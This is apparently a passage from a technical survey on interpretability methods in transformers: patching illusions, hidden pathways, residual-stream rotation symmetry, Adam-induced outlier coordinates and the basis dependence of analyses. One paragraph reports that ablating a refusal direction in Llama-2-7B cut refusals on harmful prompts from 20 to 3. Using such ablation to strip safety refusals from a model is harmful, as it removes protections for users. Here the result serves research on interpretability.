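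*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, in base models and their post-trained versions, and concluded that these neurons cannot account for the differences in confidence between the two. Because this comparison covered only weights, it does not show whether post-training changes how strongly the neurons fire. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) ablated entropy neurons in cases where the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. The models switched between relying on the prompt and relying on their training more often than after ablations of 100 random sets of neurons. Rescaling all the logits equally cannot change which token ranks first, so if the top-ranked answer switches, the cause must be the neurons' remaining direct effect or, in LayerNorm models, the final bias, which the divisor does not shrink.

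### How a patch can use a difference that the network ignores

A causal test such as patching might seem immune to inert properties, since it measures a change in the output. This is true when the patch replaces a whole activation. Many studies replace only the part along one direction, because models often seem to represent a feature as a direction. If v is a unit vector, patching activation h_A into h_B along v gives

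h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

Researchers usually find v with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts v by gradient descent until the patch produces the output that changing the feature should cause.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that such a patch can succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose an activation has two entries and the output equals the second. The first entry is 1 or −1 depending on a feature of the input, but nothing reads it, so it is causally disconnected. The second entry could affect the output but is always 0 on real inputs, so it is dormant. The table shows the effect of patching (1, 0) into (−1, 0).

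| Part replaced | Resulting activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Along (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Along (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

In the last row, the two activations have components of 1/√2 and −1/√2 along v. The difference is √2, and multiplying it by v gives (1, 1), which the patch adds to (−1, 0). The activations differ only in the first entry, but the patch adds half of that difference to the second entry, where it changes the output. Swapping which activation is patched gives (0, −1) and an output of −1. The diagonal direction therefore appears to control the output, although the feature does not affect it.

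This patch fails the invariance requirement for inert variation. The network gives the same output for (1, 0) and (3, 0), but patching (3, 0) into (−1, 0) along the diagonal gives (1, 2) and an output of 2, whereas patching in (1, 0) gives an output of 1. The size of the measured effect therefore depends on the first coordinate, which the network never reads.

### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in a task where a sentence names two people, repeats one of the names and stops just before the other. Given "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed some milk to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research on GPT-2 Small had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position of the repeated name to the residual stream, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use it to select the other name. It had found no significant role for the MLP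 in layer 8, which lies between the two groups of heads.

They ran DAS on that MLP's hidden activations and on the residual stream after layer 8, then tested the directions it found on new names and sentence templates. The main measure is the percentage by which a patch reduces the gap between the two names' logits. A reduction of 100% closes the gap, and a larger one reverses it. "Readable part" in the table means the direction without its null-space component.

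| Part replaced | Reduction in logit gap | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: whole hidden activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP: DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: readable part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream: DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: readable part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
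| Residual stream: null-space part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The MLP results resemble the two-entry example. The DAS direction has a substantial effect, but most of it disappears without the null-space component, and replacing the whole activation has a slight effect in the opposite direction. The direction's two components have similar lengths, about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture that works best in theory. In the residual stream, the DAS direction works almost as well without its null-space component. This null space covers only the query matrices of three heads already known to use the position, so other heads can still read the excluded component, which explains the small effect of that component.

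A second set of experiments tested factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL. Patching along a DAS direction could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect again disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the direction's null-space component. Patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect.

They connected this to ROME, a method that edits a fact by adding a matrix of the form abᵀ to an MLP's output weights. In layers 20 to 35, a one-dimensional intervention on the activations closely reproduced ROME's edits, but removing the intervention's null-space component eliminated almost all of its effect. This may explain an earlier finding that ROME can edit a fact in layers that do not seem to store it. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where a model stores a fact.

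### Whether it is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that natural activations vary along null-space directions, so a faithful direction can have a null-space component too. Their example is a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' paper, which turns an input x into the hidden activation (x, 0, x) and applies the weights (0, 2, 1) to it, so the output is x. Makelov and colleagues treat the third entry as the faithful representation and (1, 1, 0)/√2 as the illusory one, although patching along either gives the same output.

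The readable part of the third direction, (0, 0, 1), is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that patching an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 5 along the full direction but only 1.8 along the readable part. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the direction seems to fail the test even though it is faithful.

That figure depends on using the readable part at its reduced length of about 0.45. A patch along a direction requires a unit vector, and with (0, 2, 1)/√5 the output is again 5. Wu and colleagues mention in a footnote that the original code does rescale the vector. They expect rescaling to increase the loss, but in this example it removes the loss completely. However, the supposedly illusory direction also passes the rescaled test. This network has only one readable direction, so both readable parts point the same way and the test cannot be used to distinguish the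 two directions. The example supports the point that a null-space component does not disqualify a direction, but it does not explain away the MLP results, where the readable part has little effect.

Wu and colleagues also regard flipping 4.2% of predictions as a failure to find any structure, since DAS reached around 85% in their own work on another model. They add that the logit gap can be misleading, because an intervention that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the gap without changing the prediction. This is a fair warning, but the average gap in the experiment was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. Reducing a gap of that size by 46.7% lowers the odds to about 6.5 to 1, a considerable change for one direction in one layer.

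Their objection to the factual recall experiment is stronger. The original study trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may not generalize, and it need only make the model return the other prompt's answer. The experiment shows that such patches are easy to find, but it gives little evidence about how DAS performs with proper training and test sets.

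The remaining disagreement is about what counts as part of the mechanism. In the two-entry example, let a and b be the components of the activation along (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, so that the output is (a − b)/√2. On real inputs a and b are equal, so one could say that both carry the feature and cancel exactly, and that the patch reveals this by changing only a. The algebra is equally consistent with saying that the feature lies in a direction the later weights cannot read.

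Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but doubt that exact cancellation is common. They found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices. If the procedure finds a position signal in an untrained layer, finding one in the trained layer is poor evidence that training put it there. They recommend applying DAS to the residual stream, through which all information at a position passes, and checking a direction by means other than its effect on the output. Patching the whole component is a simple check, but it cannot rule out cancellation.

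### Harmless and harmful departures from natural activations

The patched activation (0, 1) never occurs on a real input. Grant and colleagues found that such departures are common. Patching with the average difference between two classes, SAE reconstruction and DAS all produced activations outside the natural distribution. Combining coordinates from two natural activations can produce an activation outside that distribution. In a separate example where natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc.

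They call a departure harmless if it lies in the behavioural null space. For a function ψ and a set X of activations, this contains every v such that ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for all x in X. They call a departure "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind but affects the output after the intervention. In their example, a small network with three ReLU units assigns an input to class A if the units' sum is positive and to class B otherwise. The patch adds the average difference between the classes to the class B activations.

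| Activation | Three hidden units | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Natural A, case 1 | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| Natural A, case 2 | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| Natural B, both cases | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Patched B, case 1 | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Patched B, case 2 | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

Both patches change the class from B to A, so the outputs alone would not distinguish the two cases. In case 1 the change comes entirely from the third unit, which no natural input activates. In case 2 it comes from the first unit, which natural class A inputs also use.

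A departure can also have no effect on the prompts a researcher tests but change the output on others, so a null result on one set of prompts does not prove that the departure is inert. Whether a departure is harmful depends on what the researcher is claiming. In slides for the paper, Grant and colleagues distinguish finding "a computational pathway" that does something from finding "the computational pathway". Activating a hidden pathway is compatible with the first claim but undermines the second.

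Their proposed remedy adds a term to DAS training that pulls patched activations towards natural ones with the same feature values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the departures from natural activations without lowering accuracy. It reduces harmless and harmful departures alike, and they acknowledge that they have no general way to distinguish the two.

Later evidence suggests that a patch's closeness to natural activations is a poor guide to whether it succeeded legitimately. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. After a successful patch, Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to see whether the success depended on them. On a task about gendered pronouns, patches that succeeded through a hidden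 pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than patches that succeeded legitimately, so two standard distance measures did worse than chance at identifying the patches that relied on hidden pathways.

DAS was especially likely to use the added pathways. When the pathways pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, 81% to 100% of DAS successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on them. For subject–verb agreement, the share was at most about 7% in GPT-2 but reached 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

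Liu and Chen's test restricts later neurons to the range they show in natural runs with the same output, then measures how much of the decision disappears. A null-space change does not affect those neurons, so it scores zero. The test identified most successes that relied on out-of-range neurons. It was unreliable when each neuron stayed within its usual range but the combination was unnatural.

In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on out-of-range activity. The exception was a version of DAS that excluded the direction found by ordinary DAS and the main directions of variation in the activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement relied heavily on out-of-range activity, although Liu and Chen cannot confirm that the mechanism was unnatural. These results suggest that ordinary patches seldom depend on the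 kind of hidden pathway the test can detect. They are weaker evidence about the case Makelov and colleagues described, which involves the hidden activations of an MLP. The null space is much larger there than in the residual stream, which Liu and Chen patched.

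## Rewriting a model in rotated coordinates

Because of normalization layers and null spaces, some changes to an activation have no effect even when the weights stay fixed. If we also adjust the weights to match, we can rotate a transformer's whole residual stream, making every coordinate a mixture of the old ones, without changing the model's output for any input. Many interpretability results are about individual coordinates of the stream, so it matters what, if anything, makes those coordinates special.

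### The rotation, step by step

A matrix R is orthogonal if RᵀR = RRᵀ = I. Multiplying a vector by R rotates it, sometimes with a reflection, and preserves its length. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proved that a transformer with RMSNorm and no explicit gains computes the same function after the following changes.

| Part of the model | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
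| Embedding vector of a token | e | Re |
| Weights and bias that write to the stream | W_out, b_out | RW_out, Rb_out |
| Weights and bias that read from the stream | W_in, b_in | W_inRᵀ, b_in |
| Unembedding | U | URᵀ |

The new embedding starts the stream at Rx instead of x. Because R preserves length, RMSNorm without a gain gives

N(Rx) = Rx / √(‖Rx‖²/d + ε) = R N(x)

so normalizing and rotating can happen in either order. As *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves, this holds exactly for any ε, and also if the layer has one gain shared by all coordinates. The reading weights then undo the rotation:

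W_inRᵀ N(Rx) = W_inRᵀR N(x) = W_in N(x)

The sublayer's queries, keys, values and MLP neuron activations are therefore unchanged, and its nonlinear steps produce the same result z. The sublayer then adds R(W_out z + b_out) to a stream that already holds Rx, so the sum is R times the original sum. The next sublayer therefore receives a rotated copy of the original stream, and the same argument applies at every sublayer up to the unembedding, where Rᵀ cancels the rotation and the logits are identical to the original model's.

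A gain with different values for different coordinates would invalidate this argument, because stretching along the axes and then rotating differs from rotating and then stretching. Folding the gain into the matrix that reads the normalized vector removes the problem. Multiplying a normalized vector n by the gain g is the same as multiplying it by diag(g), the matrix with g on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Since W_in(g ⊙ n) = (W_in diag(g))n, one can multiply each column of W_in by the matching gain and set the gain to 1. LayerNorm's bias b folds in the same way, by adding W_in b to the reading bias. Every matrix that reads from a normalization layer absorbs that layer's gain, and the unembedding absorbs the final normalization layer's gain.

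For a numerical example, take the toy network with an extra sublayer. Suppose its reading weights, (2, 1), come from folding a gain of (2, 1) into weights of (1, 1), and let R have rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6).

| Step | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Initial stream | (3, 4) | (5, 0) |
| Sublayer's update | (1, −1) | (−0.2, −1.4) |
| Final stream | (4, 3) | (4.8, −1.4) |
| After dividing by length | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.96, −0.28) |
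| Reading weights | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Output | 2.2 | 2.2 |

If the gain had stayed explicit, the rotated model would multiply (0.96, −0.28) by the gain (2, 1), apply the rotated weights (1.4, −0.2), and output 2.74.

The skip path forces every sublayer to use the same R, because otherwise the model would add vectors written in different coordinates. Ashkboos and colleagues wanted a different rotation for each block, so they had to insert a matrix into every skip connection to convert from one set of coordinates to the next. Van Nierop (2024) derives the same constraint in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*.

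Apart from scaled orthogonal matrices, invertible matrices generally fail because they stretch different vectors by different factors. For example, doubling only the first coordinate turns (3, 4) into (6, 4) and raises its length from 5 to 7.2, a factor of 1.44. For (4, 3), the factor is 1.71. No fixed change to the reading weights can compensate for a factor that differs from token to token.

### Which maps each architecture allows

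*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that LayerNorm's mean subtraction treats the all-ones vector 𝟏 differently from every other direction. With the gains folded, a rotation still commutes with LayerNorm if it maps 𝟏 to itself or to −𝟏. This restriction is mild, since rotations of GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional stream have 294,528 degrees of freedom and those that fix 𝟏 have 293,761.

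Converting LayerNorm to RMSNorm, as described earlier, removes even this restriction by folding the mean subtraction into the embedding and the writing weights. After a general rotation R, the converted stream is perpendicular to R𝟏 instead of 𝟏, so its entries no longer average to zero.

Keeping the gains explicit restricts the choice of rotation far more. After a rotation R, the gain matrix diag(g) would have to become R diag(g) Rᵀ. In the toy network, this matrix has −0.48 in both off-diagonal positions, so it mixes coordinates, which a list of per-coordinate gains cannot do. Sweeney proves that if no two coordinates have the same gains in every RMSNorm layer, the only orthogonal maps that keep the gains explicit are signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and flip some of their signs. Two coordinates with the same gains in every layer could still be rotated into each other.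 In five public checkpoints, Sweeney found groups of up to 345 coordinates with the same gain in a single layer, but no two coordinates whose gains matched in every layer.

| Normalization | Allowed orthogonal maps of the stream |
|---|---|
| RMSNorm, gains folded | All |
| RMSNorm, distinct gains explicit | Signed permutations |
| LayerNorm, gains and mean subtraction folded | All |
| LayerNorm, only gains folded | Those that map 𝟏 to 𝟏 or −𝟏 |
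| LayerNorm, distinct gains explicit | Permutations, with or without flipping every sign at once |

The signs matter in practice. Sweeney took an adapter (a small set of weight changes from fine-tuning) that gave Qwen2.5-1.5B an accuracy of 0.945 on a sentiment task, and moved it to a relabelled copy of the model. Accuracy was 0.944 when the adapter's coordinates were reordered and their signs flipped to match the copy, but fell to 0.523, no better than without the adapter, when the coordinates were only reordered.

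### Attention heads and MLP neurons

Attention heads have their own coordinates, which can change independently of the residual stream. Without rotary position embeddings, a head's score for positions i and j is

(W_Q xᵢ)ᵀ(W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)xⱼ

before the usual scaling. Only the product W_QᵀW_K matters, so for any invertible matrix A, one can replace W_Q with AW_Q and W_K with (A⁻¹)ᵀW_K. For instance, doubling every query and halving every key has no effect on the scores. The value and output weights have the same freedom, because W_O W_V = (W_O B⁻¹)(BW_V) for any invertible B. François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, accordingly propose working with the products W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V, which stay the same under all these changes.

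Wang and Wang (2026) prove in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* that, for weights in general position, attention has no symmetries beyond these maps and the reordering of whole heads. Their group for the full model is a product of the groups for its layers and includes no rotation of the residual stream, so the title's "complete" describes the attention weights better than the whole network. In GPT-2 Small, each of the 144 heads allows a free choice of two 64 × 64 matrices, which gives 1,179,648 redundant dimensions. van Nierop adds the 293,761 from rotating the stream and puts the total at 1.3% of the model's parameters.

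Rotary position embeddings reduce the freedom in the queries and keys. They insert a rotation Φ between the query and the key, and Φ turns each pair of coordinates by an angle that depends on the distance between the two positions. The matrices A and (A⁻¹)ᵀ then cancel only if Aᵀ commutes with Φ for every distance. Wang and Wang find that in standard implementations this leaves one rotation and one rescaling per pair of coordinates, so a head with 64-dimensional queries has 64 degrees of freedom instead of 4,096. The value and output weights keep all their degrees of freedom because rotary embeddings do not act on the values.

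The hidden neurons of an MLP cannot be rotated without changing what the model computes, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 90 degrees first gives (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The neurons can be reordered if their input and output weights move with them. Zhao and colleagues explain that ReLU also allows positive rescaling, since multiplying a neuron's input weights by 3 and dividing its output weights by 3 cancels out. The architecture therefore gives MLP neurons a privileged basis, but it gives the residual stream none once the normalization parameters have been folded into the adjacent weights.

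### Practical uses of rotation

SliceGPT uses the rotation to make models smaller. Ashkboos and colleagues ran text through a model, found the directions along which its activations were largest, and rotated the stream so that these directions became coordinate axes, ordered from largest to smallest. They deleted the last coordinates along with the matching rows and columns of the weights. Deleting 25% of the coordinates of LLaMA-2 70B raised its perplexity from 3.32 to 4.60 and preserved 96% of its average score on five question-answering and reasoning tasks, or 99% after a little fine-tuning. In the original coordinates, deleting only a few of the columns with the smallest norms raised perplexity into the thousands.

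*QuaRot* (2024) uses the same invariance in quantization, which stores numbers with very few bits. One very large coordinate makes quantization inaccurate, because the available values must cover a wide range and so lie far apart. QuaRot spreads large values over many coordinates by rotating the stream with Hadamard matrices, whose entries all have the same size. In four dimensions, such a matrix can turn (20, 0, 0, 0) into (10, 10, 10, 10).

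The rotation is exact in both methods, and only the deletion or rounding that follows is approximate. But QuaRot would help little if trained models' activations were already spread evenly across their coordinates.

### Outlier coordinates in trained models

If nothing distinguishes the axes, a feature should lie along a random direction and contribute only about 1/√d of its size to each of the d coordinates. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023), a study from Anthropic, tries to explain why trained models don't fit this pattern. Tim Dettmers had reported that certain coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times as large as any other. In their 200-million-parameter model, Elhage and colleagues found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once in a test batch.

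They used kurtosis as a measure that needs no threshold. It is roughly the average fourth power of a vector's entries divided by the square of their average second power. The entries of a random direction in a high-dimensional space, or of a sum of such directions, behave like samples from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. A much higher value means that a few coordinates dominate. For a vector with 1,280 entries, the maximum is about 1,280, reached when only one entry is nonzero. A value of 3 does not prove that the axes are arbitrary. The model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3, and randomly rotating them brought it almost exactly to 3.

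Elhage and colleagues then tested two possible causes. One was LayerNorm, whose mean subtraction and per-coordinate gains depend on the axes. They trained a model with RMSNorm and a single shared gain, which behaves identically in all rotated coordinates, and found that its outliers were at least as extreme.

When the researchers rotated the trained RMSNorm model, its loss changed very little compared with the baseline of about 3.02 and with the variation between random seeds. This counts against the other candidate explanation, rounding, in which a model might benefit from keeping large and small values in separate coordinates because floating-point numbers lose precision when the two are added. The researchers also trained models with fixed random rotations wherever a sublayer read from or wrote to the stream, and measured kurtosis in both sets of coordinates.

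| Rotations during training | Kurtosis in the stream's coordinates | Kurtosis in the sublayers' coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| None | Far above 3 | The same coordinates |
| One rotation shared by all sublayers | About 3 | Similar to the ordinary model |
| A different rotation for every read and write | About 3 | Slightly above 3, mostly in early layers |

All three models reached essentially the same loss, so a transformer does not need special axes to perform well. The outliers follow the coordinates in which the sublayers' weights are stored, and they become large only when the sublayers share those coordinates. This suggested that the outliers come from the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights during training. Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam, the standard optimizer, but did not consider this proved.

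### How Adam depends on the axes

Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient of the loss. Adam also divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. On the first step, apart from the learning rate and a small constant, this replaces each entry of the gradient with its sign.

If the gradient is (3, 4), gradient descent moves along (0.6, 0.8) and Adam moves along (1, 1). In the rotated coordinates of the toy network, the gradient is (5, 0), and both methods move along (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the original coordinates. The rotation therefore changes Adam's move but not gradient descent's. As Singh (2026) shows in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Adam does respect signed permutations, because reordering the coordinates only reorders their squared gradients, and squaring removes the signs. Signed permutations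 are also the maps that an RMSNorm model with distinct explicit gains allows.

Singh tested this on pairs of two-layer transformers learning modular addition. He rotated every head's query and key weights by the same matrix in one member of each pair, so both members started with the same function, and he trained them on the same data in the same order. After the first step under Adam, their logits differed about 10,000 times as much as those of a pair that differed only by a perturbation of size 10⁻⁷. By the end of training, the products W_QᵀW_K, which do not depend on the choice of coordinates, differed by 56%. Under gradient descent, and under a version of Adam with one scale shared by all weights, the rotated pairs differed no more than the perturbed ones. This shows that Adam can take two copies of the same function to different solutions. However, Singh rotated weights inside the heads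 and did not look for outliers in the residual stream.

Caples and Neuhaus, in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, ran the comparison that the Anthropic study had left open. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with gradient descent plus momentum, and measured excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3). It passed 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with gradient descent, although the second run needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. They call the result conclusive. It is hard to dispute that changing the optimizer removed the outliers in this model, but a result from one small model is not enough to establish that Adam is the only cause in larger ones. They also leave open how Adam's updates align features with the axes.

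### Normalization and other optimizers

*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) found that both the optimizer and the architecture affect outliers. Its measure is the kurtosis of the coordinates' typical sizes over many inputs, which ranges from 1, when all coordinates are equally large, up to d. Under Adam, outliers appeared with LayerNorm, RMSNorm and RMSNorm without gains. They were much weaker in a design that replaces the standard normalization layers with other safeguards to keep training stable. At 7 billion parameters, average kurtosis exceeded 600 with pre-normalization but stayed below 10 in the new design, with about the same loss.

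This does not contradict the Anthropic result. A normalization layer that treats all directions alike cannot favour one axis, but it can affect how large an outlier grows after the optimizer has favoured one. He et al. conclude that extreme outliers come from combining pre-normalization with an optimizer that scales each weight separately.

Their evidence on the optimizer comes from training with SOAP, which rotates each weight matrix's gradient into coordinates estimated during training, applies Adam there and rotates the resulting update back. In a 125-million-parameter model with LayerNorm, switching from Adam to SOAP at the same learning rate reduced average kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and slightly improved the model's predictions. SOAP still scales each coordinate separately, but the coordinates differ between weight matrices. This resembles Anthropic's model with a different rotation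 for every read and write, where the sublayers had no common axes to reinforce.

He and colleagues also offer a partial explanation of where outliers come from. When a model's activations for different inputs become more alike, either some coordinates must grow larger than others, which raises kurtosis, or the coordinates must become more correlated. A rotation can exchange one for the other, so which happens depends on the axes. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) argues that Adam favours unequal coordinates and SOAP favours correlated ones. It supports this with a bound on the growth of kurtosis, but its experiments are on image compression, not language models.

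The largest test so far used Muon, an optimizer that sets all the nonzero singular values of each update to 1, an operation that gives matching results in rotated coordinates. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with Muon, RMSNorm with a single shared gain, and an extra learned matrix after the embedding. Its excess kurtosis was 0.04, compared with values as high as 1,818.56 in standard models. Outliers are therefore avoidable at this scale, but *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) cautions that the optimizer's contribution has to be separated from that of the architectural changes.

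Changing the optimizer only for fine-tuning has a much weaker effect. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared models fine-tuned with Muon and with Adam on eight benchmarks. Muon gave lower activation kurtosis on four, slightly higher on two and about the same on two. The effect is probably weaker because pretraining has already established the outliers. Caples and Neuhaus similarly guess that a model trained with Adam would keep its special axes if training continued with gradient descent, because gradient descent does nothing to remove them.

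The axes may also help make Adam effective. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025) found that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of the parameter space. Anthropic's rotated models performed no worse, but Anthropic rotated only the coordinates of the residual stream. Adam may therefore benefit from the axes of other parts of the network, such as the MLP neurons, which the architecture itself distinguishes.

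The architecture allows the residual stream to be rotated, but training breaks this symmetry. A coordinate that stands out in a trained model is a real feature of those weights and evidence about how training went, but not a feature of the function the weights compute. Rotating the Anthropic model removes its outlier coordinates and makes any list of important coordinates meaningless, yet barely changes its loss. The large activations survive because a rotation preserves length. In the toy network, (5, 0) becomes (3, 4) on returning to the original coordinates, and its length is still 5. Searching for the direction of the large activations therefore works in either version of the model, while searching for a large coordinate works only if that direction lies near an axis.

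## Neuron indices, component counts and similarity scores under a change of basis

Running the same analysis on a model and on a rewritten copy of it shows whether the result depends on the choice of coordinates.

### Lists of important coordinates

Sweeney applied this test to several kinds of published analysis. Arditi and colleagues, for example, found a direction in the residual stream that controls whether a chat model refuses harmful requests. Sweeney reproduced this analysis on Llama-2-7B by subtracting the mean activation on 128 harmless prompts from the mean on 128 harmful ones. Removing the direction cut refusals from 20 of 20 harmful prompts to 3. Sweeney then relabelled the model with a signed permutation and compared the direction's ten largest coordinates before and after.

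The two lists had essentially no coordinates in common. The same was true for a direction that controls sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) and for gradient-times-activation attribution in four models. For a sentiment direction in TinyLlama, the lists shared 0.05 coordinates on average, as expected for two random lists of ten from 2,048. Mapping the labels back restored all ten coordinates for refusal and attribution. The sycophancy direction, transformed to match the relabelled model, changed the model's behaviour as much as before, with a mean error below 0.00003. The directions were therefore still valid, and only their coordinate numbers depended on the labelling.

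A signed permutation is a mild test because it sends each coordinate to a single coordinate, whereas a rotation mixes them. Gradient-times-activation attribution multiplies each coordinate by the derivative of the output with respect to it. If the output is 2h₁ + h₂ and the activation is (3, 4), the scores are 6 and 4. Flipping a coordinate's sign also flips its derivative, so its score is unchanged. But the rotation from the previous section turns the activation into (5, 0) and the gradient into (2, −1), so the scores become 10 and 0. The total is still 10, but one version of the model has two important coordinates and the other has one, so relabelling the coordinates can't make the scores match. Sweeney proves that signed permutations are the only orthogonal maps that always turn an edit to k coordinates into another edit to k coordinates.

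A list of residual stream coordinates therefore describes one checkpoint (a saved set of weights) with its gains left explicit. The test also has to use the symmetry that applies to the listed items. Relabelling the residual stream does not affect MLP neurons, so Sweeney reordered the neurons to test an analysis that locates facts in particular neurons of the BERT model. The numbering of an SAE's latents is also arbitrary, whatever coordinates the model uses.

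### Counting components

Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions along which a set of activations varies, and the variance along each. These variances are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix S, so a rotation leaves them unchanged. A count of components names no coordinates, unlike a list of neuron indices, but researchers still need a rule for which variances are large enough to include.

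One such rule is column-permutation parallel analysis. It takes the matrix of activations, with one row per token and one column per coordinate, and shuffles each column independently. This keeps each coordinate's values but breaks the relationships between coordinates. The analysis then recomputes the component variances and repeats the process many times. Starting with the largest component, it keeps each one whose real variance exceeds, say, the 95th percentile of the corresponding shuffled variances, and stops at the first that doesn't.

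Karasan shows that the result depends on the coordinates, because the average covariance after shuffling is

E[S_shuffled] = diag(S)

which keeps the diagonal of S and sets everything else to zero. A rotation preserves the eigenvalues of S but not its diagonal. In the following example, activations in two dimensions vary along a single line, and the second version of the model rotates that line by 45 degrees.

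| | Line along the first axis | Line rotated by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of the covariance matrix | (2, 0) and (0, 0) | (1, 1) and (1, 1) |
| Variances of the components | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Average covariance after shuffling | (2, 0) and (0, 0) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Largest variance after shuffling | 2 | Slightly above 1 |
| Components kept | 0 | 1 |

In the first version, shuffling does not change the variances, because the second coordinate is always zero. The real variance does not exceed the shuffled variance (both are 2), so the analysis keeps nothing. In the second version, shuffling destroys the correlation between the coordinates, so the component passes easily. Karasan gives a three-dimensional example that also respects LayerNorm's restriction on rotations. At the 95th percentile, 40 tokens are enough to guarantee the difference.

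Karasan measured the practical effect of rotation in a pipeline that judges whether a retrieved text contains the evidence needed to answer a question. The pipeline counts the components of the text's activations and measures how much of the answer's activations lies in the subspace those components span. Karasan tested five small models on three datasets, with five rotations per model, for a total of 75 comparisons. In the median comparison, the rotation changed the count for 79% of the texts and the verdict for 26%. In a control on 1,200 texts, new random shuffles without rotation changed 74 counts and no verdicts.

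The pipeline also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which depends on the axes too. Karasan removed this standardization to isolate the effect of the shuffled reference. The real variances were then the same in both versions apart from rounding, yet the count changed for 1,141 of 1,200 texts, which is hard to attribute to anything but the reference. The cause of the changes in the verdicts is less certain, because the count typically moved by only 2 from about 39, and standardization also affects the final score directly.

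A better shuffling scheme cannot solve the problem. Suppose a procedure builds its reference from the activations alone, preserves the distribution of each coordinate exactly, and gives matching results in all rotated versions. It must then preserve the distribution along every direction, since any direction is a coordinate axis in some version. Karasan proves that this fixes the whole joint distribution, including the correlations the reference was supposed to remove. A procedure can avoid this by dropping one of the requirements, for example by drawing the reference from a Gaussian with the same total variance.

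Karasan also built two scores from inner products between activations, which a rotation preserves because (XR)(XR)ᵀ = XXᵀ. Rotating the models changed these scores by less than 10⁻⁷. AUROC is the probability that a text with the evidence scores higher than one without it. The two scores had median AUROCs of 0.697 and 0.712, compared with 0.703 for parallel analysis, so removing the dependence on coordinates did not visibly worsen performance here. However, none of the scores was much use, because the probability that the model assigned to the answer did almost as well, at 0.689.

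### Cosine similarity and a few large coordinates

The cosine similarity of two activations is x·y/(‖x‖‖y‖). It stays the same if both vectors rotate together or if either is multiplied by a positive number, so it respects the rotation symmetry of the residual stream. It does not respect LayerNorm's invariance to adding a constant to every entry. The vectors (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 1) have a cosine of −1. Adding 10 to every entry raises it to 0.99, although LayerNorm's outputs don't change. Subtracting each vector's mean first keeps the cosine at −1 in both cases.

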